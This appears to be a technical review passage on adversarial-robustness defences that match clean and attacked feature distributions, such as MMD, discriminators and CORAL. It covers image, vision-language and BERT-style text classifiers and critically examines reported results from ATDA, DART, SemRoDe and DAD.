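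Single-step training is a weak baseline, so adding the same terms to adversarial training with ten steps of PGD is a more informative test. PGD accuracy rose from 53.0% to 60.2% on CIFAR-10, with no change in clean accuracy, and from 24.0% to 30.9% on CIFAR-100. It fell by one point on Fashion-MNIST. On SVHN, the model learned nothing useful with or without the added terms.

These tests predate AutoAttack. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (Levi, Attias and Kontorovich, 2022) later used AutoAttack to evaluate ATDA on CIFAR-10, with a larger network and a budget of ε = 0.031, about 8/255. ATDA had a robust accuracy of 40.1% and a clean accuracy of 76.9%, compared with 51.5% and 85.1% for standard PGD adversarial training. These results don't support the idea that ATDA improves on standard adversarial training, though if the ATDA network trained on single-step examples, as in the original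 design, the weaker training attack could account for much of the deficit. The comparison also doesn't re-test ATDA's original gain over single-step training, because it included no network trained on FGSM alone.

### DART: matching when the target images have no labels

Distribution matching has a clearer purpose when a defender needs a robust classifier for one domain but has labelled images only from another, because ordinary adversarial training on the first domain would require labels. *DART* (Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this setting. It uses labelled source images, such as photographs, and unlabelled target images, such as sketches.

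They start from a bound on the classifier's risk on attacked target images. Apart from an allowance for finite samples, it is

$$\text{adversarial target risk} \le \text{source risk} + \max_{\text{perturbations}}\left[d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 2\lambda\right].$$

The three terms resemble those in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, except that the divergence and λ (the total error of the best single classifier on both domains) are computed for the perturbations that maximize their sum, so the bound covers every permitted attack.

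Standard domain adaptation assumes that λ is small and ignores it. DART includes a substitute. The best classifier can't have a higher total error than the classifier in training, so the latter's errors on the source and the attacked target give an upper limit on λ. The target has no true labels with which to count those errors, so DART uses pseudo-labels, which are predictions from an earlier version of the network. The resulting objective is

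$$\min_\theta\Big(L_{\text{source}} + \max_{\text{perturbations}}\big[w_1\,\Omega(\text{source},\text{attacked target}) + w_2\,L_{\text{attacked target}}\big]\Big),$$

where Ω is the chosen measure of discrepancy between the two sets of features, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights.

Each training step draws a batch from both domains and runs five steps of PGD on the target images. In ordinary adversarial training, each perturbation depends only on its own image and label. Here the attack also raises Ω, so when Ω is MMD, the best perturbation for one target image depends on the features of every other image in the batch. Training then updates the network's weights to lower the whole objective. From time to time, it also replaces the network that supplies the pseudo-labels with a newer one that is more accurate on a small labelled validation set, if there is one. The method therefore still needs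 a few target labels or another way to check accuracy.

In most experiments Ω was a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the domains apart. DART had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on 35 of the 46 pairs of source and target domains. Experiments compared the discriminator with MMD and CORAL on only one pair, photographs to sketches. The table gives robust accuracy on sketches under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255. The source images could be clean, attacked to raise the classification loss, or attacked to change the predicted probabilities as much as possible.

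| Source images | Discriminator | MMD | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.5% | 73.7% | 76.5% |
| Attacked to raise the loss | 77.7% | 76.6% | 80.3% |
| Attacked to change the probabilities | 78.8% | 74.9% | 79.3% |

MMD came last in every row. With clean source images, it also scored below the 76.1% that DART reached on the same pair without a discrepancy term, though results varied enough between repeats that this difference could be chance. Worse initial pseudo-labels may have put MMD at a disadvantage. Before any defence, adaptation with MMD gave a clean accuracy of 68.7% on sketches, compared with 74.0% for the discriminator.

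The order changed with a simpler method that attacked only the source images, where MMD reached 65.7%, the discriminator 60.9% and CORAL 53.8%. Wang and colleagues don't specify the kernel in their MMD formula, so a badly chosen bandwidth could explain some of MMD's results. The comparison also covers only one pair of domains, which is not enough to rank the three measures.

The discriminator was more useful on digits. When DART transferred from synthetic digits to digits on photographic backgrounds, removing the discrepancy term lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 66.5% to 44.8%. But that term reduces the difference between the two digit datasets as well as the difference between clean and attacked images. Most classifiers run on the same kind of image they were trained on, so only the second difference exists and the benefit could be much smaller.

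### Discriminators in place of a kernel

In ordinary adversarial training, a discriminator receives the features of an image and estimates whether the image is clean or adversarial. Training updates the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the classifier's feature layers to cause more of them. If even a good discriminator does no better than chance, the two sets of features are hard to tell apart. Three defences use this idea in different ways.

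In *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (2021), Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues computed the classifier's cross-entropy loss only on clean images. Adversarial images affected the network only through a discriminator, which also received the class label so that it could compare adversarial images of cats with clean images of cats. The method therefore tests whether matching adversarial and clean data within each class can replace the usual loss on adversarial examples.

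On CIFAR-10, the better version of the distribution-matching method classified 59.4% of images correctly under PGD, compared with 40.1% for adversarial training and 53.3% for TRADES, which matches predictions on pairs of clean and adversarial images. Under AutoAttack, the distribution-matching method's accuracy fell to 37.3%, compared with 36.1% for adversarial training and 43.5% for TRADES. Distribution matching therefore produced about as much robustness as adversarial training, but its large lead under PGD disappeared under the AutoAttack evaluation.

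Bashivan and colleagues also checked whether the discriminator's estimate of the divergence predicts a loss of accuracy. They used one trained discriminator to score attacks of several types and strengths, most of them absent from training. Attacks with larger estimated divergences also had larger differences between clean and adversarial error. This result is more encouraging than the logit gaps from ATDA. But stronger attacks change features more and cause more errors, so divergence and error would probably rise together even if reducing the divergence did nothing for robustness.

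Levi and colleagues kept the usual losses and added a discriminator. In the backward pass, a gradient reversal layer multiplies the discriminator's gradient by a negative number before it reaches the feature layers, so the same update improves the discriminator and changes the features to make its task harder. The version built on TRADES reached 53.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.1% for TRADES alone, and clean accuracy also rose slightly. The robustness gain is small but larger than the variation between runs, which was below 0.2 points. A version built on ordinary cross-entropy reached 89.6% clean accuracy, compared with 85.1% for standard adversarial training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.7 points lower.

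Hou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, gave the discriminator a second output that predicts the class of an adversarial image. As in Bashivan and colleagues' method, the classifier's own loss covers only clean images. Hou and colleagues report 71.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 54.9% for TRADES.

The tests don't provide strong enough evidence for that lead of almost 17 points. The evaluation included neither AutoAttack nor an adaptive attack, and its PGD attack seems to have been weak. The iterated form of FGSM lowered the accuracy of TRADES to 40.5%, over 14 points below the PGD result, although the two attacks are almost the same. The new method's accuracy was about 71% under both attacks. The network may have been robust, or both attacks may have failed for the same reason. A 22-point drop from PGD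 to AutoAttack, like the one in Bashivan and colleagues' experiments, would eliminate the lead over TRADES.

### How a discriminator and a fixed kernel behave in training

MMD's witness function acts somewhat like a discriminator. With a fixed kernel, it can be computed exactly for each batch, whereas a discriminator has to be trained by gradient descent while the features keep changing.

A discriminator can concentrate on whichever features currently distinguish adversarial from clean data, while MMD with a single-bandwidth Gaussian kernel weights all directions equally. If an attack shifts 5 features out of 512, random differences in the other 507 add noise to every distance the kernel uses. The discriminator also learns from many batches, whereas an MMD estimate normally uses one batch at a time.

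Both MMD and a discriminator can lose their gradient when the two sets of features are far apart. For MMD, this happens at distances of several kernel bandwidths. For a discriminator trained with cross-entropy and gradient reversal, the gradient from an adversarial image is proportional to the probability the discriminator assigns to the image being clean. If it assigns 99% probability to the image being adversarial, that factor is 0.01. A discriminator that learns too quickly can therefore leave the feature layers with almost no gradient. Levi and colleagues start the reversal at a low strength and raise it gradually during training.

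Another risk is mode collapse, where the network gives many attacked images the same few feature vectors because the current discriminator classifies them as clean. Minimizing MMD directly counters this by pushing adversarial points apart. Bashivan and colleagues tried two discriminator losses, one from a standard generative adversarial network and one from the Wasserstein version, which limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein loss reached 59.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.4% for the standard loss, and they suggest that it suffers less from vanishing gradients and mode collapse. The difference was only 3 points under AutoAttack.

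The Wasserstein loss is closely related to MMD. Both take the largest difference in averages over a limited class of functions, but MMD limits the functions' norm in the kernel's space, while the Wasserstein distance limits their slope. MMD's limit allows an exact solution without a second network, but makes the class less flexible. Apart from DART's single pair of domains, the main evidence on whether this trade-off is worthwhile comes from a comparison of distances on text, covered in the next section.

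### Why discard the pairs?

A defender who matches only distributions ignores which clean image each adversarial one came from. Two older methods use that information.

Adversarial logit pairing, from 2018, compares the logits within each pair, and TRADES, from 2019, compares the predicted probabilities. As Levi and colleagues write it, the TRADES loss for one image is

$$L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big),$$

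where $x'$ is the attacked copy of $x$, $p$ gives the predicted class probabilities, and λ here is just a weight. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they separate. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.5 on the copy, with the rest on "dog", the divergence is 0.51.

Pairwise matching is the stricter condition. Let $x_i$ be the features of a clean image and $y_i$ those of its attacked copy. The biased estimate of MMD is the length of an average of displacements in the kernel's space, and an average can't be longer than the average length of its parts. For a Gaussian kernel,

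$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}_b = \Big\|\frac1n\sum_i\big(\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(y_i)\big)\Big\| \le \frac1n\sum_i\|\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(y_i)\| \le \frac1n\sum_i\frac{\|x_i-y_i\|}{\sigma}.$$

If the copies are on average a tenth of a bandwidth from their originals, MMD is at most 0.1 and MMD² at most 0.01. If every copy has the same features as its original, MMD is zero. But a zero MMD doesn't mean that the copies match their originals. In the four-point example from the first section, attacks A and B both move every copy away from its original and still leave MMD at zero.

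The effect of matching also depends on what the defender pairs. TRADES pairs predictions on clean and adversarial images, so perfect matching makes the MMD between those predictions zero but may leave a gap between features at an earlier layer. That gap doesn't reduce robust accuracy, which depends only on predictions.

The argument for the looser constraint is that a classifier doesn't need all the agreement that pairing requires. With ten classes, ATDA's mean and covariance terms match 65 numbers, however large the batch, while pairing the logits of 32 images matches 320. Many of the extra constraints concern differences that don't change the predicted class, and meeting them could use up capacity that the network needs for clean images.

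Bashivan and colleagues also argue that pairwise methods correct the particular adversarial examples used in training, whereas training a network to mislead a discriminator might protect against any perturbation that the discriminator could have detected. To test this, they trained a network on handwritten digits with a penalty on the distance between each clean image's features and those of its adversarial copy. This network reached only about 80% robust accuracy and generalized poorly to other attacks, while their own method reached 97.7% under PGD. However, TRADES, which also uses pairs, reached 94.8% on the same digits, so the weak result may be due more to that particular penalty than to pairing in general.

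The evidence from stronger attacks favours matching each adversarial image to its clean original. TRADES, which does this, was more robust than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack in both CIFAR-10 comparisons, by 1.6 points in Levi and colleagues' experiments and by 7.3 points in Bashivan and colleagues'. The stricter constraint left clean accuracy almost unchanged in the first comparison but lowered it by 4 points in the second. Logit pairing has weaker support. In Hou and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it beat adversarial training by about 4 points under PGD but by only 0.3 points under iterated FGSM.

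Levi and colleagues combined pairwise and distribution matching by adding a discriminator to TRADES, and gained 0.7 points under AutoAttack. This is the most direct estimate here of what distribution matching adds to pairwise matching, though MMD might add more or less than a discriminator.

### What recent vision-language models use

The same choice arises for CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA and similar models. Training such a system from scratch on adversarial images is very expensive, so defenders often fine-tune only the encoder and put it back into the existing model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, do this with two losses. The first is

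$$L_{\text{vis}} = \|F_{\text{orig}}(x) - F_\theta(x')\|^2,$$

where $F_{\text{orig}}$ is a frozen copy of the original encoder and $F_\theta$ is the encoder in training. This is pairwise matching against a fixed target. Each attacked image has to produce the features that its own clean original had before fine-tuning. Because the frozen encoder never changes, the network can't lower this loss by making clean features more like adversarial ones.

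The second loss moves the features of an attacked image towards the text features of its own caption and away from those of the most similar caption belonging to another image in the batch. This loss also relies on knowing which image is which, because each image must be matched to its own caption.

Pairing each adversarial image with its clean original makes sense for captioning because the model has to describe each particular image. If an attack exchanged the features of a cat on a sofa and a cat in a tree, the set of features would stay the same, but both captions would be wrong. The same exchange wouldn't harm a classifier, which should label both images "cat". Matching within classes therefore solves the problem for classifiers but doesn't help when almost every image needs its own answer.

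The older CLIP fine-tuning methods FARE and Sim-CLIP also keep the new encoder close to the original features. Malik and colleagues argue that this limits how robust the encoder can become. They took encoders already adversarially trained on very large collections of images and text, then trained the language model to work with the new features. Under strong attacks, this raised captioning scores by an average of 28 points on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with encoders that stayed close to CLIP. The new encoders had also received far more adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from dropping the constraint. Malik and colleagues got the freedom they wanted from pairwise matching by retraining the rest of the system, without a distribution-matching term.

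## Does the same objective work for text classifiers?

The most detailed comparison of MMD with other distances comes from research on text. In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained two language models to match clean and attacked sentences, and tested four measures of the gap between the two kinds of sentence.

### What changes when the attacker swaps words

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but a word in a sentence either changes or stays the same. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) defines the attacker's options by giving each word $w_i$ a set $S(w_i)$ of near-synonyms. For a sentence $x$ of $n$ words, the permitted attacks are

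$$S_{\text{adv}}(x) = \{(w'_1,\dots,w'_n) : w'_i \in S(w_i)\cup\{w_i\}\}.$$

This set is finite but far too large to search completely. In a 20-word sentence with 50 candidates per word, there are about 600 trillion ways to replace exactly six words. TextFooler, a widely used attack, instead ranks the words by their importance to the prediction, then works down the list looking for replacements that lower the classifier's confidence. It needs the model's output scores but not its weights. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists other approaches, including genetic algorithms, gradients, and a second model trained to produce the changes.

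A language model represents each word as a vector, called its embedding, and replacing a word can move that vector a long way. Some defences, such as FreeLB++, train on small shifts of the embeddings within a fixed radius, but many real substitutions move the embedding further than that. Taking more and larger steps doesn't solve the problem, because it can garble the text. When Formento and colleagues ran about 30 large steps of FreeLB++ on a golf headline and mapped the result back to words, part of it read "strong lost partners love the majors".

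Text attacks therefore usually limit the change in meaning instead. In the SemRoDe experiments, a separate network turned the original and altered sentences into vectors, and the angle between the two vectors could not exceed 0.5 radians. The attacker could also change at most 30% of the words.

These limits are imperfect. One attack replaced "juicy role" with "fecund role" in a film review, and another turned golf's "majors" into "the commandant". The bounds in the earlier section assume that an attack leaves the correct label unchanged, which is less certain for changes to text than for small changes to pixels.

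### How SemRoDe trains a classifier

Formento and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018, and RoBERTa, a later version with improved training. Their main dataset was MR, a set of sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.

At the start of training, SemRoDe attacks 10% of the training sentences and stores the results, which makes about 850 attacked sentences for MR. Each training step then passes clean and stored attacked sentences through the network. The network combines the vectors of all the words in a sentence into one list of 768 features, which a final linear layer uses to predict the label. The loss is

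$$L = L_{\text{base}} + \lambda L_{\text{dist}},$$

where $L_{\text{base}}$ is the cross-entropy on clean sentences, $L_{\text{dist}}$ is the distance between the two sets of features, and λ is a weight, normally 1.

SemRoDe has no classification loss on the attacked sentences, so it never uses their labels and would miss a class swap like the one in the earlier example. Formento and colleagues' plots suggest that no such swap occurred. The attacked reviews formed their own clusters beside the clean ones, leaving a gap that the distance term could reduce. However, the loss does not ensure that attacked positive reviews move towards clean positive ones.

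The kernel is uncertain. The appendix names a Gaussian kernel but gives no bandwidth, and its final formula contains no kernel at all:

$$L_{\text{dist}} = \big\|\mathbb{E}[h_{\text{clean}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{adv}}]\big\|^2,$$

where $h$ is a feature vector. This is MMD² with a linear kernel, close to the term that Song and colleagues used for images, and a Gaussian kernel with a very wide bandwidth would behave almost the same way. The results may therefore show the benefit of matching average features, and not of matching whole distributions.

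### Accuracy under attack

"After-attack accuracy" is the term for robust accuracy in papers on text. The table gives it for MR, with SemRoDe trained on TextFooler sentences. Of the other three attacks, PWWS takes its replacement words from the WordNet dictionary, BERTAttack from a language model's guesses, and TextBugger from a different set of word embeddings than TextFooler uses. "Best rival" is the highest score among six other defences, and the defence with that score can differ from row to row.

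| Model | Attack | No defence | Best rival | SemRoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | TextFooler | 13.8% | 20.0% | 39.0% |
| BERT | PWWS | 21.2% | 31.4% | 37.8% |
| BERT | BERTAttack | 32.6% | 34.6% | 44.6% |
| BERT | TextBugger | 5.8% | 11.0% | 28.6% |
| RoBERTa | TextFooler | 12.0% | 25.2% | 54.8% |
| RoBERTa | PWWS | 24.0% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
| RoBERTa | BERTAttack | 33.2% | 39.8% | 56.6% |
| RoBERTa | TextBugger | 5.0% | 9.8% | 42.2% |

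Clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points for BERT and 0.8 for RoBERTa. Each result comes from one training run and 500 test sentences, so sampling error alone is about 4 points either way. Most of the gains are much larger than that, though a single run can't show how much they would vary across runs.

The gains extended to SST-2, another dataset of film reviews, and AG-News, a dataset of news stories sorted into four topics. These figures are for training and testing on TextFooler.

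| Model and dataset | No defence | Best rival | SemRoDe | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | 30.4% | 58.4% | 69.4% | −0.6 points |
| BERT, SST-2 | 11.4% | 27.4% | 40.2% | +0.2 points |
| RoBERTa, AG-News | 32.2% | 60.0% | 61.2% | −0.2 points |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 14.2% | 34.0% | 46.6% | 0 |

On AG-News, the best alternative to SemRoDe was ordinary adversarial training on the same kind of TextFooler sentences, with their labels. With RoBERTa, SemRoDe beat it by only 1.2 points, a difference too small to mean much.

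### Training on one attack and facing another

SemRoDe also generalized well across attacks. Whichever of the four attacks supplied the training sentences, BERT scored 38.2% to 40.0% on MR under TextFooler and 28.2% to 29.4% under TextBugger. The attacks share few replacements. For a given word, the candidates from TextFooler's source and from WordNet overlap by only 1.6% on average, so the network can't have been relying on a memorized list of substitutions.

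RoBERTa's results were similar, except after training on BERTAttack sentences. That version scored 46.2% under TextFooler and 56.4% under TextBugger, while the other three scored about 55% and 43%. The same reversal appears on AG-News, so the two columns may have been swapped by mistake for these models.

BERT trained on PWWS sentences from AG-News did worse under PWWS than the undefended model, with an accuracy of 45.0% compared with 56.2%. Training on any of the other three attacks gave at least 75.4%. Formento and colleagues don't explain the difference, and without repeated runs it is impossible to tell whether PWWS sentences are unsuitable for this dataset or one run went badly.

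### How much of the gain comes from MMD?

For BERT on MR under TextFooler, SemRoDe outperformed ordinary adversarial training on the same kind of attacked sentences by about 21 points (39.0% against 18.4%). The margin is surprising because SemRoDe's MMD loss uses no labels, while adversarial training does, but the two methods also differed in which layers they trained. In the published settings, the MMD runs froze the first 11 layers of the network and trained only the last ones, while the listed baselines trained every layer.

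Freezing layers could itself affect robustness, for example by making it harder for the network to memorize 850 attacked sentences. In an experiment that varied λ, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 13.8% at λ = 0, 31.8% at 0.1, 39.6% at 0.5, 39.4% at 1 and 31.8% at 10. Most of the gain came between 0 and 0.1, but the λ = 0 figures are identical to those of the undefended model, which had no frozen layers, so this gain may combine the effects of freezing and MMD. The further rise of almost 8 points between 0.1 and 0.5 is better evidence for MMD, assuming both runs froze the same layers. A run with frozen layers and no matching term would separate the two effects, but Formento and colleagues don't report one.

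They report that the Wasserstein distance between clean and attacked features fell during training, although the loss used MMD. This is a useful check, but the distance also falls if the network shrinks all its features.

### MMD against three other distances

One of the alternatives was optimal transport, which measures the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another. If movement is measured by squared distance, the best way to turn {0, 1} into {1, 2} is to move 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, which gives an average squared distance of 1. Moving 0 to 2 and leaving 1 in place would give an average of 2. With ordinary distance, the minimum average is the Wasserstein distance. Unlike a Gaussian kernel, optimal transport still gives a strong gradient when the two sets are far apart.

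Finding the exact plan is slow, so Formento and colleagues used the Sinkhorn algorithm, which finds an approximate plan by repeated rescaling. The approximate plan can spread each point over several destinations, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. They then subtracted half of each set's distance to itself, so that two identical sets have a distance of zero. As the temperature rises, this corrected distance approaches a form of MMD.

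The table compares the distances for BERT on MR, trained on TextFooler sentences. CORAL matches covariances, as in the image experiments.

| Distance | TextFooler | PWWS | BERTAttack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 21.2% | 32.6% | 5.8% |
| L2 distance | 8.0% | 14.6% | 26.6% | 2.4% |
| CORAL | 21.0% | 27.0% | 37.8% | 10.2% |
| Optimal transport | 28.6% | 37.4% | 35.6% | 13.4% |
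| MMD | 39.0% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 28.6% |

MMD came first in every column, but its lead over optimal transport ranged from 0.4 points under PWWS to more than 15 under TextBugger. Training with optimal transport was also unstable and worked only for a narrow range of settings.

Formento and colleagues suggest that MMD did better because it aligns "lower statistical components" than the other two, which may help when each training step uses only a small batch. This description is wrong in principle for a Gaussian kernel, which is characteristic and therefore makes MMD a true metric, as *Keep it Tighter* (2021) notes. The explanation makes much more sense if the loss matched only the averages, as the appendix's final formula implies.

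In that case, MMD had to match 768 averages, while CORAL had to match 295,296 variances and covariances. A batch of 64 sentences, the size mentioned in the paper, is far too small to estimate that many. Optimal transport has a related problem. Two batches from the same distribution contain different sentences, and with 768 features even the best-matched points can be far apart, so the transport plan moves features to remove differences that are only due to chance.

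A simpler explanation for CORAL's poor result is the scale of its loss. The CORAL formula divides by $4 \times 768^2$, or about 2.4 million, while the printed MMD formula has no divisor. A difference of 0.1 in every average gives an MMD loss of 7.68, while a difference of 0.1 in every entry of the covariance matrix gives a CORAL loss of 0.0025. With the same λ, CORAL may have had almost no influence on training. The published search over λ appears to cover only MMD, so the table isn't enough to conclude that matching averages is better than matching covariances.

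### Why did the L2 distance make things worse?

Accuracy under every attack was lower with the L2 distance than with no defence. Formento and colleagues do not define what the L2 baseline compares. If it pairs each attacked sentence with its original, the result is evidence against pairwise matching for text. That would be consistent with earlier work they cite, which found TRADES and similar losses ineffective for language.

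The L2 distance may instead have paired unrelated sentences. Only a tenth of the training sentences had attacked copies, and training drew attacked sentences from a separate stored set, so most clean sentences in a batch had no partner. For independent clean and attacked features $x$ and $y$, the average squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-y\|^2 = \|m_P-m_Q\|^2 + V_P + V_Q,$$

where $m_P$ and $m_Q$ are the average features and $V_P$ and $V_Q$ measure how widely each set is spread. The first term is the gap between the averages, which the defender wants to close. But the other two also reward the network for making all sentences alike. Suppose clean and attacked reviews both have features of −1 when negative and +1 when positive, in equal numbers. The distributions already match and MMD is zero, but the average squared distance between random pairs is 2. Reducing it would pull positive and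 negative reviews together, leaving an attacker less distance to cover.

This would explain the poor result, though confirming it would require the code. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang et al., 2022) guards against such a collapse with a loss that pulls the embeddings of synonyms together and pushes those of other words apart. MMD with a Gaussian kernel also pushes points apart, but it does so for any two points in the same set, whatever their labels.

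### Limits of the method and its tests

Formento and colleagues acknowledge that SemRoDe doesn't match adversarial and clean data within each class, and that this might reduce robustness. SemRoDe also doesn't regenerate the attacked sentences as the network changes. Formento and colleagues tried generating new ones every epoch for BERT on MR and saw no significant improvement, perhaps partly because most of the network was frozen, so it changed little.

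SemRoDe also offers no protection against an attacker who alters embeddings directly, though the paper describes such access as unlikely in practice. Against an attack that instead uses gradients to choose replacement words, the model trained with SemRoDe classified 67.6% of sentences correctly, compared with 55.6% for the undefended model.

Another set of tests changed the attacker's search method. Under a plain greedy search, which doesn't rank the words first, SemRoDe's accuracy was 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the undefended model and 12.6% for ordinary adversarial training. SemRoDe's result was almost a third lower than its accuracy under TextFooler. It also improved accuracy under attacks that insert characters, from 48.0% to 58.8%, although it had trained only on word substitutions.

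The attacks that the paper calls adaptive are variations on standard attacks. None searches for sentences that exploit the matching term, for example by keeping an attacked review's features close to those of clean reviews with the opposite label. SemRoDe's robustness to an attack designed against it is therefore unknown.

### Larger language models

Formento and colleagues tested only classifiers and left generative models to future work. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), a later paper by SemRoDe's lead author, cites the method but presents an attack on large language models rather than a defence.

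The most similar method for such models is *SafeInt* (2025), which defends against jailbreaks, prompts worded to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. It changes the model's internal features so that a jailbreak resembles an openly harmful prompt, which the model is more likely to refuse. Like SemRoDe, it moves one group of inputs towards another without matched pairs. But it uses a classifier and a contrastive loss, which moves jailbreak features closer to those of harmful prompts and further from both those of safe prompts and their own original values.

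*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes methods that reward a model for giving stable answers when the wording of a prompt changes. These methods are closer to matching individual pairs of prompts than to MMD. No published study appears to have applied SemRoDe's objective to a large language model, so the evidence for MMD on text is limited to classifiers the size of BERT and RoBERTa.

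## Can maximum mean discrepancy train a denoiser placed before the classifier?

SemRoDe and the earlier image defences all retrain the classifier. A denoiser cleans each image before the classifier receives it, so the classifier can stay unchanged. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) built such a defence around MMD. They call it Distributional-discrepancy-based Adversarial Defense (DAD) in *One Stone, Two Birds*, the conference version of their *DDAD* paper, and motivate it with the bound on adversarial risk discussed earlier.

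### The main rival: purification by diffusion models

Most recent denoising defences use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. The defence adds Gaussian noise to the incoming image, which masks the adversarial perturbation, and then runs the model to remove both.

The amount of noise is hard to choose. In a talk on this work, *Leveraging Distributional Discrepancies For Accuracy-robustness Trade-off*, Zhang (2025) explains that too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, while too much can change what the image shows. Most methods add the same amount to every image. A variant that Zhang helped develop chooses the amount for each image using the score, a vector that points toward images with higher probability under the diffusion model. The vector gets longer as the perturbation grows, so its length indicates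 how much noise the image needs. But this variant still adds noise to clean images, which lowers clean accuracy. It also needs a trained diffusion model and runs slowly.

Zhang and colleagues argue that diffusion purification solves a harder problem than necessary. It needs an accurate estimate of how probable every possible image is, whereas DAD only has to measure the difference between two samples. DAD also has more information, because its denoiser trains on attacked images and their labels. A diffusion model trained on clean images uses neither, so if DAD outperforms diffusion purification, the improvement isn't necessarily due to MMD.

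### Training the denoiser

Zhang and colleagues first tune the deep kernel (described earlier) for test power on clean and attacked images, then freeze it. The classifier is already trained and also stays frozen.

Each training step then takes a batch of clean images, attacks them, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and passes the noisy images through the denoiser. It updates only the denoiser's weights, to lower

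$$L = \widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_{p}(\text{clean},\ \text{denoised}) + 0.01\,L_{\text{ce}}(\text{denoised}),$$

where the MMD uses the frozen kernel and $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the classifier's cross-entropy on the denoised images.

The random noise is much larger than the attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 0.25 × √3072, or about 13.9, while a perturbation at ε = 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74. The denoiser must therefore learn to remove heavy noise in general, which may stop it from specializing in one attack. Without the added noise, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 67.5% to 65.3%.

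The training images come from the minimum-margin attack, a faster alternative to AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues chose it so that they could test the denoiser on attacks it hadn't seen in training. They don't specify in their algorithm whether the attack targets the classifier alone or the classifier and denoiser together. If it targets only the classifier, the denoiser never trains on images designed to defeat it, whereas adversarial training attacks the current network at every step.

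Freezing the classifier removes two of the shortcuts discussed earlier, because the denoiser can't lower MMD by shrinking the classifier's features or by moving the features of clean images towards those of attacked ones. However, Zhang and colleagues tune the kernel to tell attacked images from clean ones before freezing it, while training uses it to tell denoised images from clean ones. The frozen kernel may respond only weakly to other differences between denoised and clean images, such as blur from the denoising.

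The MMD term also uses the paired estimator, which never compares a denoised image with its own original. Only the cross-entropy term penalises a denoiser that turns an image of a cat into a convincing image of a dog, and its weight is a hundredth of the MMD term's. Too much weight on the matching term stalled training in the earlier class-swap example, but DAD's accuracy shows that its denoiser largely avoided this problem.

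### Deciding when to denoise

Denoising damages clean images. When every image passed through the denoiser, the classifier got 85.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, about 9 points lower than without the denoiser. DAD therefore also uses the tuned MMD as a detector.

At test time, DAD collects a batch of 100 images and computes the MMD² between it and a reference batch of clean images not used in training. If the value is below a threshold, the whole batch goes straight to the classifier; otherwise, it goes through the denoiser first. Zhang and colleagues used validation data to choose thresholds of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet.

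The detector raised clean accuracy from 85.1% to 94.2% but lowered robust accuracy from 71.8% to 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop. The detector probably wasn't missing attacked batches, since robust accuracy was the same at every threshold they tried from 0.05 to 0.70.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table compares DAD with the most robust baselines in the *DDAD* paper and with entries from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026. The perturbation budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. PGD+EOT is a version of PGD for defences with random components.

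| Dataset and defence | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Adversarial training, best baseline | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 63.4% | AutoAttack |
| Diffusion purification, best baseline | WideResNet-28-10 | 90.2% | 55.8% | PGD+EOT |
| DAD | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.2% | 67.5% | PGD+EOT |
| RobustBench, best on the same network | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.2% | 67.7% | AutoAttack |
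| RobustBench leader | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| Adversarial training, best baseline | ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 35.0% | AutoAttack |
| Diffusion purification, best baseline | ResNet-50 | 70.7% | 42.2% | PGD+EOT |
| DAD | ResNet-50 | 78.6% | 53.9% | PGD+EOT |

DAD outperforms the paper's own baselines on both measures, by a much larger margin on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, its lead in robust accuracy depends on the baselines chosen. With a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, DAD reached 67.7% and the best baseline 66.6%, a gap not much larger than the variation between DAD's runs. RobustBench also lists two adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 networks, published in 2023 and 2024, with robust accuracies of 67.3% and 67.7%. Those networks were trained with 20 million extra synthetic images, and the top-ranked network with 300 million, whereas Zhang and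 colleagues report no extra data for DAD.

DAD's clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of any of these networks, but it was measured on batches containing only clean images. Nearly all of those images skip the denoiser, so the figure is essentially the accuracy of an undefended classifier.

DAD would not qualify for the RobustBench leaderboard if its denoiser uses random noise at test time. RobustBench excludes randomised defences because they often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust.

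### Different attacks for different defences

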